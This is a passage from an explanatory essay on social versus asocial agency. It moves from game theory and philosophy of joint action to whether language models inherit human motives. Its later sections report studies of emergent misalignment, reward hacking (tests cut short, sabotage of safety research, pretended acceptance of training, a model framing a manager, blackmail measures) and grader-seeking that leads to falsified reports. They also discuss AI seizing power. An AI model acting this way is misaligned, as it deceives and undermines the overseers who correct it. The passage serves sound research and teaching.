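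An agent can protect itself by making its help conditional. Mohamed and Huhns describe experiments by the computer scientist Sandip Sen in which agents helped only those who had helped them or could help them later. These agents did better in the long run than purely selfish ones. But an agent that helps only for a future return adopts goals instrumentally, and may drop partners who have nothing to offer. The drivers with time limits helped strangers without asking for anything back, but protected themselves by helping only when they could still meet their own deadlines.

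Honest people also cause problems when they want incompatible things. In one of Luck and d'Inverno's examples, Anne is using a cup as a paperweight and Bill wants to drink tea from it. Bill can try to drink without moving the cup, ask Anne to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel. An agent that had adopted both their goals would face the same options. Castelfranchi notes that compromise is easier with goals that come in degrees, such as being rich, than with all-or-nothing goals, such as marrying Paul. If two people want to marry Paul, an agent can't give each of them half of what they want. It could use weights to decide whose goal to prefer, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the person who loses may not accept them.

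### Respect without adoption

Even a perfectly generous agent could treat people badly. For example, a collector's stamps might be worth 5 to her, while an agent could use the same paper to make something worth 8 to somebody else. An agent with λ = 1 towards everyone would take the stamps, even though it counts her loss in full. More concern for everyone's payoff would therefore not protect her. She needs an agent that treats the stamps as hers to decide about.

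In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "nice" agent as one that gives other agents' preferences some weight of their own. (Clippy is a nickname for an AI that wants only paperclips.) If aliens don't want to die, for example, a nice agent treats that in itself as a reason not to kill them. It also helps others on their own terms when doing so requires little sacrifice, but it need not want what they want. Carlsmith rejects the extreme view that one should simply try to satisfy everybody's preferences, partly because some people are sadists.

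Carlsmith asks readers to imagine a group of kind, law-abiding people whose favourite use of their money is making paperclips. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, just as they may dislike someone's noise music or stamp collection, but by ordinary liberal standards it is none of the neighbours' business. He calls preferences about what other people do within their own sphere "meddling preferences", and he thinks a visitor to a peaceful civilisation of paperclip makers should mostly leave it alone.

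Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that when people have preferences about each other's private choices, respecting those choices can be incompatible with giving people what they all want. In his example, a prudish man and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If an agent respects each man's choice about his own reading, the lewd man will read the book and the prude won't, though both would prefer the prude to read it instead. If the agent adopts all their preferences, it will make the prude read a book he doesn't want to read.

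This kind of respect resembles Sen's commitment more than his sympathy, since it restricts what an agent may do even when breaking the rule would give people more of what they want. It also needs limits. Carlsmith accepts that we may enter someone's home to stop them from abusing a child, and he leaves open what counts as a person's property and how much we may tax rich paperclip makers to help the poor.

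Respect would not guarantee a good future either. Carlsmith imagines his paperclip makers gradually and honestly acquiring most of the world's wealth and power, while everyone else lives safely on generous plots of their own. Most of the universe's resources would then become paperclips, which he would consider a catastrophic waste. He thinks a future with plenty of love and joy also needs agents who want those things and have enough power to bring them about.

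## The case that human agency is shared from the start

Every agent described so far starts with its own goals. Any concern for others is added to these, as a weight on their payoffs, a motive for adopting their goals or a rule about respecting their property. Some philosophers, economists and psychologists think this misdescribes human beings. They hold that people can act and reason as a "we" from early childhood, and that a theory that starts from separate individuals will miss this no matter how many social motives it adds.

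### Two people painting a house

Suppose Maya and Tom are painting a house together. Two strangers with different employers might paint the two halves of a semi-detached house on the same day and keep clear of each other's ladders, but they would not be painting it together. Three well-known accounts differ on what Maya and Tom have that the strangers lack.

Michael Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts from the way individuals plan. Someone who plans to visit her sister next month has to buy a ticket at some point, and she can't also plan to spend that week in Paris. If she never takes the means to her end, or her plans conflict, she is irrational by the ordinary standards of planning. Bratman thinks the same standards can produce acting together if people's intentions have the right content. Applied to the house, his conditions are:

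- Maya intends that she and Tom paint the house, and Tom intends the same.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Bratman's equivalent condition for a joint trip rules out throwing one's companion into the trunk of a car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other as they work. If Maya has bought red paint and Tom has bought blue, they have something to settle.
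- Each will keep the intention if the other does, and not otherwise. Perhaps neither can do the job alone, or it would be no fun.
- Each can know all this about the other.

People who share an intention need no further motive to help each other. If Tom runs out of paint at the top of the ladder, Maya should bring him some, because his painting is part of what she intends. In his lecture slides on the house-painting case, Bratman concludes that each is normally ready to help the other. Their reasons for painting can be quite different, since Maya may want to sell the house while Tom just likes painting.

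Margaret Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks people who act together also owe each other something. If Tom climbs down at noon and says he is going home, Maya can demand that he carry on, but it isn't obvious that a passer-by could. Gilbert's own example is a man who stops halfway through a walk to the bank. Neither person can drop out without fault unless the other agrees or the two have some other understanding.

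Gilbert attributes this to a joint commitment. Maya and Tom each openly express their readiness to pursue the goal "as a body", which roughly means behaving as a single agent with that goal would. If the goal is one coat of paint, Tom should not repaint a wall that Maya has finished. Once both have expressed their readiness, neither can cancel the commitment alone. The resulting obligation need not be moral, since two burglars can owe it to each other to continue a burglary that both ought to abandon.

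Gilbert also holds that Maya and Tom could have painting the house as their collective goal while each secretly plans to get out of it. Bratman's reply to her, *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022), objects that if neither of them intends that they paint, we should expect the work to break down, even though their agreement may explain why each could reproach the other. He accepts that people who act together often have obligations to each other, but he thinks these obligations need a separate justification and are not part of what acting together is. For example, two admirers of Ayn Rand who insist they owe each other nothing can still play in a string quartet. Bratman's account seems better at explaining how the house gets painted, and Gilbert's at explaining why Maya feels wronged when Tom leaves.

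For the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela, the important difference is between acting as a private person, which he calls the I-mode, and acting as a member of a group, the we-mode. Suppose the house belongs to a club. On the account in Tuomela's *Response to Kirk Ludwig’s paper Methodological Individualism, the We-mode, and Team reasoning*, the club's plan to paint it can be a reason for a member to take part even if she has no private reason to. Acting in the we-mode requires a group reason of this kind. It also requires that the members succeed or fail together in reaching the goal and are collectively committed to it, so someone who wants to leave normally needs the group's permission.

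Tuomela denies that private intentions of the kind Bratman describes can amount to the we-mode, in which members look at a situation from the group's point of view. One of his reasons is that members in the we-mode have less incentive to free-ride. A critic could answer that someone who is fond of the group but has only private intentions would behave the same way. *Joint actions we mode and I mode* argues that Tuomela cannot satisfactorily distinguish the we-mode from this "pro-group I-mode", and that we should therefore prefer an account in individual terms.

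All three accounts require some cognitive empathy, since Maya has to know what Tom intends or has declared himself ready to do, but none requires affective empathy or empathic concern. An asocial agent that needed a partner could apparently meet all of Bratman's conditions, relying on Tom's intention because forcing him would be more trouble. If Tom hurt his back on the way home after the last coat, the agent's plan would give it no reason to help him. Gilbert's account requires Maya to recognise a commitment that her own inclinations can't override, which is closer to what Amartya Sen calls commitment than to what he calls sympathy. But Gilbert allows that people may honour such commitments selfishly, to avoid a rebuke. Tuomela's group member acts from something like loyalty, which is a social motive even if she doesn't care about any other member.

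If Bratman's account succeeds, it explains acting together in terms of individual planning, so it gives little support to the view that the individual is the wrong starting point. Gilbert and Tuomela do support that view, because both hold that acting together involves something beyond any collection of individual goals.

### Saturday or Sunday?

In a small body of work in economics, Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold question whether agency starts with the individual, but for a different reason. They argue that standard game theory, in which each person looks for the best reply to what others will do, can't solve a problem that most people find trivial.

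Suppose Maya and Tom can't contact each other and must each come to paint the house on either Saturday or Sunday. The job takes two people, so they get nothing if they come on different days. Painting together is worth 2 to each of them on Saturday, which will be dry, and 1 on Sunday, which will be damp.

| | Tom comes on Saturday | Tom comes on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **Maya comes on Saturday** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
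| **Maya comes on Sunday** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Both should obviously come on Saturday, but this is surprisingly hard to derive from the assumption that both are rational. If Maya thinks that Tom will come on Saturday with probability p, she expects 2p from Saturday and 1 − p from Sunday, so Saturday is better if p is above 1/3. To estimate p, she has to consider what Tom expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. If each expects the other on Sunday, each does best to come on Sunday. Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that although both prefer Saturday, this preference gives neither a reason to expect the other on Saturday.

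Caring more about each other would not help Maya and Tom coordinate on Saturday. If Maya gives Tom's payoff a weight of λ, meeting on Saturday is worth 2 + 2λ to her and meeting on Sunday is worth 1 + λ. Both values have grown by the same factor, so Saturday is still the better choice only if p is above 1/3. Even if each cares about the other's payoff as much as their own, they can both come on Sunday without either making a mistake.

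According to team reasoning, Maya should ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". She looks at the four combinations of days, sees that both coming on Saturday is best for the two of them, and does her part without first having to predict Tom's choice. This requires her to think of herself and Tom as one unit of agency. In the simplest version of the theory, it must also be common knowledge that both of them think this way.

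The difference between team reasoning and concern for the other player also matters in some Prisoner's Dilemmas. In one that Gold and Sugden consider, both players get 8 if they cooperate and 6 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players want to maximise the average of the two payoffs, which ranks outcomes as λ = 1 does. Mutual cooperation is then worth 8, mutual defection 6, and one player defecting alone 5, which makes the game very like Hi-Lo. A player who expects the other to defect will also defect, because cooperating alone would lower the average from 6 to 5. Two perfectly altruistic players can therefore both defect, whereas two team reasoners will cooperate.

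The economist Ken Binmore objects that a rational player must defect in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. If a player cooperates, he argues, the payoffs didn't include everything the player cared about. Gold and Sugden answer that the payoffs show what each player wants as an individual. Someone who acts as a member of a pair is pursuing a different objective, and Binmore assumes without argument that only individuals can be agents.

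Team reasoners also have to decide what to do if the other player may not be one. For Bacharach, people don't choose to think as a "we"; features of the situation, such as a common interest, prompt them to. Let ω (omega) be the probability that a player thinks this way, and suppose that team reasoners cooperate and everyone else defects. In the game just described, the average payoff is then

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω²

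This beats the 6 from mutual defection only if ω is above 1/2, so below that Bacharach's team reasoners will defect too. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 used earlier, the players average 1.5 when one cooperates and the other defects, and 1 when both defect. Bacharach's team reasoner will then cooperate even when almost certain that the partner will free-ride. Sugden thinks that team reasoning involves reciprocity. His team reasoners do their part only if they have reason to believe that the others will do theirs, much as some treaties bind the countries that have ratified them only after enough others have.

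In experiments with Hi-Lo games, an overwhelming majority of people choose the better option. Most theories of imperfect rationality also predict this, which weakens it as evidence for team reasoning. For example, if Maya assumes that Tom will toss a coin, she expects 1 from Saturday and 0.5 from Sunday, so she chooses Saturday. Gold and Sugden find appeals to imperfect reasoning unsatisfactory in such a simple game. They also report that 40 to 50 per cent of players typically cooperate in anonymous, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money. Bacharach's theory can explain this split, since the game prompts some people but not others to think as a "we". Differences in λ can also explain it.

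Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, proved that caring about others' payoffs, disliking inequality and wanting to repay kindness all fail to rule out the worse outcome in Hi-Lo. But he also constructed an individual motive that produces the same choices as team reasoning. Suppose Maya cares about the best joint result that her own action leaves possible. Coming on Saturday scores 2 by this measure even if Tom stays at home, because she has done her part in the best plan, while coming on Sunday scores only 1. If she cares more about this score than about her own payoff, she will come on Saturday whatever she expects of Tom.

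Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that Duijf has imitated the choices of team reasoners but left out the switch from "I" to "we". He proves that a simple change of payoffs can imitate any theory that predicts players' choices, so we can't learn how people reason from the success of one such imitation. This answers Duijf but creates a problem for team reasoning, because if an individual with an unusual motive would make all the same choices, choices alone can't show that anybody reasons as a "we".

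Even if people reason this way, the theory doesn't require them to. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) argues that choosing the outcome that is best for all players can be rational for an agent who identifies with the group. An agent that never identifies with a group makes no mistake by this standard. Intelligence alone might not lead an agent to identify with one, and some language models fail to share information with partners even when they would lose nothing by it.

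### Toddlers and chimpanzees

If humans are naturally disposed to act as a "we", signs of it should appear early in life. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has looked for these signs by comparing young children with chimpanzees.

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Tomasello tested 24 infants aged 18 months and three young human-raised chimpanzees. An adult had a problem, such as dropping a marker and failing to reach it, or trying to put books into a cabinet whose doors were shut. In control conditions the adult did similar things without needing help, such as throwing the marker down on purpose. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* reports that in six of the ten tasks, the infants gave the relevant help significantly more often when the adult needed it. The chimpanzees also helped, but less often and in fewer kinds of situation. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*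 reports that other researchers have since observed such helping in the second year of life in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, though its frequency varied.

Three chimpanzees that grew up among people may not be typical, and they might have helped because people had rewarded them before. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) therefore compared 36 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 36 infants. When a person they hardly knew was trying to reach a stick and failing, the chimpanzees helped as much as the infants did, whether or not they got a reward. They still helped when it took more effort, and in another experiment they helped an unrelated chimpanzee get food. So helping someone reach a goal is not uniquely human. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* adds that the chimpanzees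 needed clearer signals from the person they helped.

Tomasello and his colleagues found a sharper difference in joint tasks. In another experiment from 2006, Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello had children aged 18 to 24 months and three young chimpanzees do four tasks with an adult. In one game, the two players bounced a block on a small trampoline that both had to hold. Partway through each task, the adult stopped participating. Every child tried at least once to get him to start again, but no chimpanzee did. *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) mentally represent collaboration?* describes the chimpanzees as inventing a version of the game that they could play alone.

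The children may have wanted to resume what they and the adult were doing together, or they may just have wanted the block to bounce and needed somebody to hold the other side. The second explanation is harder to apply to an experiment with three-year-olds reported in *Three-Year-Olds’ Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments* (2013). Some children agreed to play with a puppet, while others played individually. When the puppet unexpectedly stopped on the way to fetch some containers, 67 per cent of the children who had agreed to play together waited for it or helped, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The analysis included only 33 children, but the result is what we would expect if Gilbert's account is right.

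*The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* also describes a version of the Stag Hunt played by chimpanzees. Each member of a pair was eating raisins when bananas appeared a few metres away, and going for the bananas meant losing the raisins. Almost every time, one chimpanzee simply set off and the other followed. They did much worse when a barrier made it hard to see each other, but they never called or gestured over the barrier before leaving their raisins. Human children in the same situation often communicated first.

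Tomasello infers from such comparisons that humans evolved a capacity for "shared intentionality", which lets them form joint goals and see themselves as bound by them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this idea to philosophers such as Bratman and John Searle, and says that acting as a "we" gave humans their special ways of taking perspectives and enforcing norms. Tomasello's explanation is that our ancestors came to depend on each other for food, which gave each an interest in the welfare of possible partners. This is compatible with genuine concern, since a motive can evolve because it benefits those who have it without being aimed at their own benefit.

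Other researchers think chimpanzees may have joint goals. The chimpanzees in the trampoline game may not have cared about a human game with a human partner. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (2021) examined grooming and play among chimpanzees and bonobos, and found that after an interruption both species went back to the same partner, usually to groom the same part of the body or continue the same type of play. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (2025), both species tried to get a passive partner to rejoin a game, though the evidence was weaker for infant bonobos. A wider review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023), also notes that chimpanzees' helping is similar to children's in similar tests.

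These findings make it hard to claim that only humans return to an interrupted joint activity. They don't show that apes feel obliged to return, because a chimpanzee that goes back to its partner may just want more grooming. The toddlers who wanted their game to continue may not have felt obliged either. The evidence that children treat agreements as binding by age three is currently stronger than the evidence that apes lack joint goals altogether.

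### Do solitary agents count?

Even if Tomasello is right about humans, it doesn't follow that every agent is social. A leopard that changes its route when an antelope moves is pursuing a goal, yet adult leopards mostly live and hunt alone. Bratman distinguishes goal-directed agents from planning agents like us, and he accepts that there may be planners who predict others well but can't share intentions. He claims only that planning, together with intentions of the right content, is enough for acting together.

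To show that agency itself is social, one has to argue that a solitary agent lacks something agency requires. It isn't enough that people learn to speak and plan from others, since someone who learned to swim from her mother can still swim alone.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives an argument of this type in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She thinks human action involves more than being drawn towards a goal, because people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She then argues that reasons are public by nature, much as Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that a word can't have a meaning only one person could ever grasp, since nothing would then count as using it wrongly. On her view, when I understand your reason, I can't treat it as a mere fact about you. If you call my name, you give me a reason to stop, and I need a reason of my own to walk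 on.

If she is right, an asocial agent, one that acts for reasons but gives other people's reasons no weight, is confused and not merely unfriendly. The leopard is not a counterexample, because it can't step back from its desires. But her argument has to show that public reasons have force for everyone, not only that everyone can understand them. Wittgenstein's point about language supports at most the claim that others must be able to understand my reasons. A person with cognitive empathy but no concern for others can understand why someone wants a glass of water without seeing that as a reason to fetch one.

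Korsgaard supports this step in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Someone who makes a plan today relies on her future self to carry it out, so her future self must be able to share her present reasons. Korsgaard thinks that what unites a person over time also allows her to act with other people. Maya's agreement with Tom would then be rather like her agreement with her future self. But an agent whose goal never changes can count on its future self to cooperate because both want the same thing. It would have no such assurance about Tom, and it would not need to accept his reasons to stick to its own plans over time.

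David Enoch raised a further problem in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Suppose Korsgaard proved that nobody counts as an agent unless they treat others' reasons as their own. A being that made plans and overcame obstacles but ignored everyone else's reasons could accept that it was not an agent and call itself a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but without that requirement. Korsgaard would still have to show either that such a being is impossible or that its plans would fail by its own standards. Otherwise, her proof would only settle what to call the being and would not make it less dangerous to others.

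## The case that AI trained on human behaviour inherits social motives

Whether or not agency has to be social, the most widely used AI systems learned to act by copying people. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, including letters, quarrels, apologies and novels. Much of that text comes from people who wanted to please, comfort, persuade or impress somebody. Developers then train the model to play a helpful character. Anyone who expects the resulting agent to be asocial has to explain what removed those motives.

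### A character drawn from human writing

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this argument from their work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one example, a model writes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this story convincingly, the model has to represent what Linda believes and what David wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate "personas", and they compare the model to an author who has to understand each character's psychology.

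In pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns a very large number of personas. In post-training, developers use conversations between a user and an "Assistant", and reinforce the answers they like. According to Marks and colleagues, this mostly refines the model's representation of the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished system behaves.

Some results support this view. Researchers trained a model on documents stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Other researchers found patterns of internal activity that represent sarcasm or secrecy in text about people, and injecting these patterns made the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Most such patterns survive post-training, and in one study fewer than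 1 per cent of the patterns in the finished model were new. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be skewed, because patterns from human text may be the easiest for researchers to recognise.

AI assistants also resemble people in ways their developers had no reason to want. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. When someone asked Claude why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of the argument, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to respond warmly, but the company presumably didn't train it to write as if it were human.

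If this account is right, the Assistant's concern for others and its knowledge of them both come from training on human behaviour, because the Assistant is one of the human-like characters the model learned to write. Yudkowsky's paperclip maker, by contrast, kept its knowledge of people separate from its motives.

The motives a model inherits need not be kind, since people also write about envy and revenge. Marks and colleagues worry that a model might portray the Assistant as resenting its developers if they seem to have mistreated it. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, it completed the thought with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from stories about AI. So the asocial agent may be one of the characters that a language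 model inherits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a model's training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better.

### Portraying a motive, being governed by it and having it

Nobody disputes that language models can portray social motives. But a model may portray these motives without being governed by them, just as a dishonest author can write a convincing honest character. Even if the motives do govern the model's behaviour, we may not be able to say that the model itself has them.

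A motive governs a system's behaviour if the system would act differently without it, including in situations it wasn't trained for. Marks and colleagues report a test of this type on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide Claude's task. Heads meant working out the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water. They stopped just before the result and let the model continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions, the model favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred, while the same model before post-training usually gave the two results nearly equal odds. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected what the model wrote even when it was writing as the user.

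To say that the system itself has the motive, we also have to rule out that something else is using the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes and could take the mask off. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims.

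An intermediate view adds a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. A model trained to keep users talking, for example, might learn to change character whenever a user seems bored. The system would then behave as if it had the goal of prolonging conversations, even if none of its characters had that goal. Every character could be fond of the user while the system as a whole treated the user as a means to that goal.

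Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with lines from a computer file, as a pure text predictor might, and didn't reveal any hidden agent. Marks and colleagues remain unsure which view is right, and they think much more post-training would give a model more opportunity to develop aims outside any character.

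Some critics think that a system without feelings can only act out social motives. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes research at the University of Southern California that compares AI systems with human sociopaths, who learn to respond to other people's emotions without sharing them. She writes that performed empathy may not be enough in AI, since it does little to stop sociopaths from doing harm. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposes giving machines a sense of their own vulnerability and making them act as if harm to others were harm to themselves.

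This criticism confuses affective empathy with empathic concern. The absence of feeling doesn't by itself show that an AI system lacks concern. If a system helped people for their own sake, even when it gained nothing, it would have this concern in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour. But sympathetic words are poor evidence of such a motive, because a sociopath can produce them too.

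A more serious problem for the persona account is that human characters behave in very different ways. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. An asocial agent would do this, but so would many businesspeople in the model's training text. The account is only useful for prediction if we can tell beforehand which character a given kind of training will bring out. Developers can't yet do this reliably, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art than a science".

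### Does safety require human-like motives?

Carlsmith takes up this question in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AI systems a messy set of strange drives that happen to earn rewards. They expect a powerful system with such drives to be catastrophic for people.

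Carlsmith agrees that the underlying motives of current systems may be strange, but he sees a difference between AI training and evolution. Natural selection couldn't make early humans want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns early on what honesty and helpfulness are, so later training can use those concepts, though it might not.

Carlsmith also argues that strange motives need not be disastrous. If an AI reshapes the future to fit its own wishes, a small error in those wishes could ruin everything. But developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power or resist correction. Its safety then depends mostly on how it judges its own actions. An agent with a rule against lying, for example, will refuse to lie now even if this leads it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith compares such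 an AI to a program that classifies photographs. Images that would fool no human can fool the program, yet it may be reliable enough for practical use. Safe behaviour might similarly require only that the AI responds well in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

In the earlier example, an AI seizes people's resources once its chance of success passes 0.1, because success brings it 100 and working with people brings it 10. Suppose the AI still has no concern for anyone, but has an aversion to seizing things that lowers the value of doing so by 95. Even certain success is then worth only 5, less than it gets by working with people, so it never attacks.

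This works as long as the AI recognises every attack as a seizure. If its aversion doesn't cover some other way of getting the same 100, perhaps tricking people into signing everything over, the threshold falls back to 0.1. Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that gave people's losses a weight of λ = 0.09 would refuse the new method too, because people would lose just as much.

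Concern for people can protect them in cases that nobody thought to forbid, which is a good reason to want human-like motives in addition to rules. But it only works if the AI judges correctly what people would lose. Carlsmith thinks safety is possible without human-like motives, though he accepts that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new circumstances. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, because people can still restrict their opportunities to take over. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than humans to refuse power despite strange drives.

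### Two ways to lose a good character

Suppose post-training has given a system a character that cares about people, and its developers then train it to get results, such as code that passes tests. Byrnes expects enough training of this kind to make a system ruthless. The system could lose its good character in at least two ways.

The AI's social behaviour might be superficial, and optimisation might gradually remove it. Whenever honesty or kindness reduces the system's reward, training weakens that tendency slightly. The weight λ that the system gives to others would then fall towards 0, leaving an asocial agent.

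Training might instead replace one learned character with another. On the persona account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being well-meaning and 1 per cent to its being malicious, and that a well-meaning programmer would put a security hole in code 1 time in 100, and a malicious one 50 times in 100. One example of the Assistant doing so changes the odds of malice from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 per cent. A second example raises it to about 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it equally often, and the odds would have stayed at 1:99. Marks and colleagues think real training is not quite this simple, but the calculation shows how a few bad acts could change the rest of a character.

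The two readings make different predictions.

| | Social behaviour is worn away | One character displaces another |
|---|---|---|
| **Motives afterwards** | Indifference (λ near 0) | Those of the new character, possibly spite (λ below 0) |
| **Where misconduct appears** | Where the system gains by it | Also where it gains nothing |
| **Effect of calling the act acceptable during training** | Small, if the rewards stay the same | Large |
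| **Effect of more training for results** | A steady decline | Little further change once the new character is in place |

### Insecure code and rigged tests

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that looks like displacement. They trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment". An indifferent agent would have no reason to make such remarks. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code.

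Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside GPT-4o. A feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters became more active in the misaligned versions of the model. Researchers could increase or reduce the misconduct by turning this feature up or down.

Betley's models copied bad examples, so they don't show what happens when a model learns by trial and error. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this later in 2025 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's production training. The models could succeed by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, for example by ending a program before the tests ran. The team described the tricks to the models in prompts or in specially written training documents. Models that learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious actors, pretended to accept their training and sabotaged safety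 research. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the models varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable. The inoculated models still cheated, but they didn't develop the other misconduct.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. They averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop them from introducing a system that monitors its internal activity. In five training runs without inoculation, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

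Inoculation is hard to explain if optimisation simply removes social behaviour gradually, because both groups learned to cheat for the same rewards. The persona account explains it easily, since cheating with permission is little evidence of a person's character. In some of Jose and Stastny's runs, misconduct also stopped rising once the model cheated nearly every time, but this is weak evidence for displacement, because a model that earns full reward on every attempt has almost nothing left to learn from that reward.

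Evidence from other models is less clear. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated MacDiarmid's experiments with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They easily got the models to cheat, but other kinds of misconduct appeared inconsistently. In the worst case they report, a model misbehaved in 14.8 per cent of all trials. In one set-up, one of the larger models behaved significantly better after training.

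Most of the misconduct came from a single test. In it, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The worst model framed a manager in 71 per cent of trials. On Betley's general questions, the cheating models that Golechha and colleagues list each gave misaligned answers at most 4.4 per cent of the time. These models mostly behaved badly where an AI had something to gain, which fits indifference better than malice.

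A defender of displacement could reply that the models learned their new character while doing tasks, so they show it mainly there. Ordinary conversation would then be the wrong place to look for it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

Golechha's team also found no benefit from inoculation. The prompt that asked models to cheat produced the most misconduct on average. In the comments on the team's post, a reader doubted that this meant much, given the low rates and wide margins of error, and the person who replied agreed.

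Learning to cheat sometimes leads to little other misconduct. Other researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a wider variety of coding tasks without telling them about any tricks. Both learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither showed much other misconduct. This was true even when the training prompts called cheating evil, which should have made cheating stronger evidence of a bad character. Neither reading predicts this result. The researchers think the models learned a set of tricks without acquiring a new personality or a general desire for reward. However, training the models directly on bad examples did produce emergent misalignment.

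### Honesty that depends on the grader

Optimisation might also change a model's motives without causing obvious misbehaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They investigated whether a model does what it thinks its grader will reward, even when its users or developers want something else.

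One copy of a model learned from invented documents that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the first copy's rate of using the first style minus the second copy's rate, so rates of 80 and 30 per cent would give a gap of 50 points. Comparing two copies rules out the possibility that the documents merely drew attention to one style.

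Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued, while the preference for one human authority over another stayed near zero. To check the method, they also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack. Its gap for one style of code was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

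They then applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed that tool to complete its task. What the model thought the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version. The same happened in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

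This gradual change is what we would expect if training for results weakens social behaviour. A character that cared about its users would not ignore their wishes in favour of what a grading program rewards. But the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would prevent the change. It also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

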